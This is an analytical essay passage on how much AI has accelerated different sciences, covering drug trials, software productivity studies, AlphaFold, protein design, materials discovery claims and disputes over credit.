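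Six forecasts are too few to judge by. Four of the drugs disappointed, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have got four right. A Biogen executive similarly objects that an AI trained on past trials may predict failure in lupus just because nearly every lupus drug has failed. Such an AI would usually be right, but it wouldn't help find the rare drug that works.

BioinvestGPT has also predicted that Biogen's lupus drug and Takeda's zasocitinib, which is being tested for two bowel diseases, will fail in trials due to report by the end of 2026. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions. Comparing a few dozen such forecasts, published in advance, with the trial results would test his view much better than argument can.

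### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many such drugs had succeeded in each trial phase they finished by the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded (88%), compared with 52% across the industry. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had. Even at the industry's Phase 2 rate of 29%, at least four of ten drugs would succeed by chance nearly a third of the time.

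More recent figures are similar. Companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs past Phase 2, against 29% for the industry, but PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* says this is based on limited data. Bilodeau (2026) also cautions in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage in Phase 1 might not last into later trials. That would make sense, because Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether the theory of the disease is right. Tolerability depends largely on a molecule's chemistry, which AI is good at.

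Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision on its use in psoriasis due in early 2027. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an older drug that blocks the same enzyme, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though the company's research president rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Human genetics had already pointed to the enzyme, so zasocitinib shows that computing can find a better molecule once the biology is known.

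Most of the discontinued drugs failed because they did not treat the disease well enough. BenevolentAI's cream for eczema was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation in a 2023 trial. Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain in 2025, after early signs of benefit in scans faded. Verge Genomics used AI to pick a target for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and its drug did not get beyond an early trial. Better reasoning might have avoided one or two of these failures, but nobody knows what causes ALS in most patients, so the data that would have ruled out Verge's target may not exist.

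Rentosertib is a harder test than zasocitinib because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scars build up in the lungs. According to the lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), nobody had linked the target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis before.

In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose of rentosertib and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. Each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the margins of error for these two results overlapped. Insilico Medicine plans to enrol 320 patients in the Phase 3 trial, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient took the drug in September 2026. Each patient will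 take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry.

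## What AI has contributed so far in different sciences

If thinking limits progress in some fields and experiment limits it in others, AI should already be speeding up the first group more than the second. The evidence only partly fits this prediction. In about sixteen months, AI went from failing most research-level test problems in mathematics to producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In theoretical physics, it has found new formulas within existing theories. Software should also have sped up a great deal, because writing it doesn't require a laboratory, while biology and materials science should have lagged behind.

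### Code and finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers who had been active a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the summed effects of all the tools 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them.

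| Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Assuming commits measure how fast people write code, these results fit Amdahl's law if writing code used to be about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing them.

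Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues made the same comparison for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, so busy periods can't explain most of the 180% increase.

A study of four large app marketplaces found that more new apps have appeared in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months after launch has not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be more valuable.

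Demirer and colleagues estimate that in software development, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. In Jones's formula, this corresponds to a θ of −3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 he assumes. It would lower his highest cap from 225 times to about 37. But software development isn't research, so the estimate is only weak evidence about the right value for science.

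*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21 to 44. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The gain was clear in newer code but small and uncertain in projects begun before 2022.

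Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how useful the additional code was, and it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

Bottlenecks can therefore appear even where no experiment is involved, but these may be easier to remove. Reviewing code is cognitive work, so the company could hand much of it to AI, whereas a biologist can't hand over the growth of a cell culture. Both studies use data from before the summer of 2026, and better models may already have eased these bottlenecks.

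### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold learned from experiments, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that experiment sets the pace in biology. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 measured structures at the time of training. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with sequences biologists have collected from related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.

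AlphaFold's main test was a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Teams submitted predictions between May and August, and independent assessors announced the results in November.

Google DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody has measured. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared some of these predictions with laboratory data. Even the predictions with the highest confidence scores had errors about twice as large as those in good measured structures, and about one in ten of them was substantially wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses.

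Biologists have also kept measuring protein structures, and better prediction doesn't seem to have reduced the demand for these experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new measured structures. One reason may be that a prediction makes the measurement easier. The X-ray pattern from a crystal lacks some of the information needed to work out a structure, and a predicted shape can help fill the gap. Some of the increase may have happened anyway, because the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may already have been growing.

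### The enzyme claim

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and built a laboratory for it. It announced the group's first result in September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 leads to investigate further.

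One AI agent noticed an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, in which the gene for a reverse transcriptase sits next to a row of short repeats, much like those in CRISPR, and a gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the system ART. The reverse transcriptase was already known, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains, so the claimed discovery is the repeats and the additional protein.

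Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, disputes that Claude found the system on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules linked to them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

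Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them.

Outsiders can't settle this without examining how Anthropic trained the model. If Anthropic is right, two groups noticed the same system independently, which makes it more likely that the pattern is real. If the drafts did influence Claude, the 21-hour figure leaves out years of Mestre's thinking. In either case, the discovery relied on data that other people had collected.

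It is also incomplete, because nobody knows what ART does. Human scientists carried out Anthropic's first experiments, which suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. The company announced the results before other scientists had reviewed them. For CRISPR, 20 years passed between the first report of the repeats and the experiment that showed their purpose. ART should take less time because biologists now know what to look for and have better tools, but they will still need the laboratory.

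### Designs and experiments by language models

Claude has a better-tested result in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a trial in which Claude designed binders, proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. For at least four targets, the binders bound at least as strongly as the best previously reported.

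On one target, 40% of Claude's protein binder designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people entered in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The comparison may overstate Claude's advantage, since the people may have had older design software. The laboratory tests still took weeks, and a binder is only a possible starting point for a drug.

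Anthropic also had Claude analyse a chemical sample from raw instrument files. Claude calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and finished its report in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* notes that a chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes per sample to do this analysis by hand. Most of the four days must have been spent on something else, so faster analysis alone would hardly have shortened the wait.

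In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had directed experiments in a robotic laboratory, designing more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for it to test. The companies said this cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The robots produced results quickly, but GPT-5 still needed many measurements. Adaptyv Bio argues that AI in biology will have to learn from automated laboratories as well as fixed datasets, though it has a commercial interest in this view.

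### Materials that exist on paper

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its program GNoME, and classed 381,000 of them as the most stable. A compound counts as stable here if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy. GNoME estimated the energies with a neural network, and DeepMind then checked the estimates with quantum calculations. But a low calculated energy doesn't show that a chemist can make the compound.

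Outside laboratories had already made 736 of the 381,000 structures, about 0.2%, independently of GNoME, so these cases support its accuracy but don't show that it led anyone to a new material. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

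The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays, while software chose the recipes and interpreted the measurements. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In the predicted crystals, each kind of atom had its own fixed positions, but similar atoms in real crystals often share positions at random. For about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known material with this kind of disorder. The A-Lab's leaders replied that a person could have analysed the samples better, but that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

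This failure suggests that experiment is not always the slow part of materials science. The robots worked quickly, and the main errors were in predicting the crystals and interpreting the measurements, both of which are cognitive work. Today's AI models might make fewer of these mistakes. However, Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research*, observe that fairly simple search methods still produce important results in chemistry and materials. They think this is because experiments are hard to predict, so trying many of them often works better than thinking hard about a few.

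In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper that had seemed to show directly that AI was speeding up materials research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper, by an MIT doctoral student, described a company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists. It claimed that they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and prominent economists praised it. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI speeds up materials research, though its withdrawal doesn't show that AI has no effect.

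### The best-confirmed results

The table compares each field's strongest result that somebody other than the AI's developers has checked.

| Field | Result | Delay before the check | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One day | Maintainers of Lean and its library |
| Theoretical physics | A formula for gluon collisions | Not reported | Researchers, by hand |
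| Software | 30% more releases | 21–30 weeks of use | Economists, from GitHub records |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2's predictions in 2020 | 3–7 months | Assessors with unpublished measurements |
| Protein design | Binders for 14 of 15 targets | Weeks | Two outside companies |
| Materials | 736 of GNoME's structures | None, since others had already made them | Laboratories that were not testing GNoME |

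Mathematics has the shortest delays, as the theory predicts, but the delays measure different things. AlphaFold's assessors compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured or were already measuring, so the wait was much shorter than it would have been for new proteins. For GNoME, we lack the number of compounds that chemists have made because the program suggested them.

### Other explanations for uneven progress

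AI may have done better in some fields because they had more training data. *Airalogy* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies using AI are concentrated in areas with large public datasets, such as protein structures, chemical compounds and medical images. Many laboratories record their results in ways that a computer can't easily use. One example in the paper is a note that reads "C: HeLa, D: Compound A, I: 45", which leaves out the drug's concentration and doesn't explain what "I" means. Yang and colleagues are promoting their own system for recording data, but the problem is real. Anthropic describes a similar problem with biology's databases, where an AI agent can reach a false conclusion by taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome.

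Some knowledge isn't in any database. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do scientific work in laboratories or outdoors. Those working on nuclear fusion handle delicate fuel capsules partly by feel, a skill that a model can't learn from text. The participants were also reluctant to trust AI with setups where one mistake could waste months. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles are, and better robots may overcome some of them.

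Automatic checking is another advantage. Tests can check a model's code and Lean can check its proofs, so the model can be trained with immediate feedback. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with thousands of known protein structures. GNoME's developers could automatically check a compound's calculated energy, but not whether anyone could make it.

AI companies also chose which fields to work on. They employ programmers and sell coding tools, so they had good reasons to improve their models' coding first. Anthropic's biology group had existed for only a few months when it announced ART, so some of biology's apparent lag may just reflect a later start.

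These explanations account for AlphaFold's success better than the share of the field's work that is experimental. Finding a protein's structure used to be mostly laboratory work, yet AI succeeded because there were plenty of data and a reliable test. But biologists had produced both by experiment, so a shortage of training data often results from an earlier experimental bottleneck.

Data, checking and company priorities are less able to explain the result for software, which has all three advantages, yet software releases rose by only 30%. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing fields that need equally little laboratory work but differ in how easily a computer can check the answers. For example, if AI sped up ecosystem theory much less than mathematics, the difference could not be due to the time experiments take.
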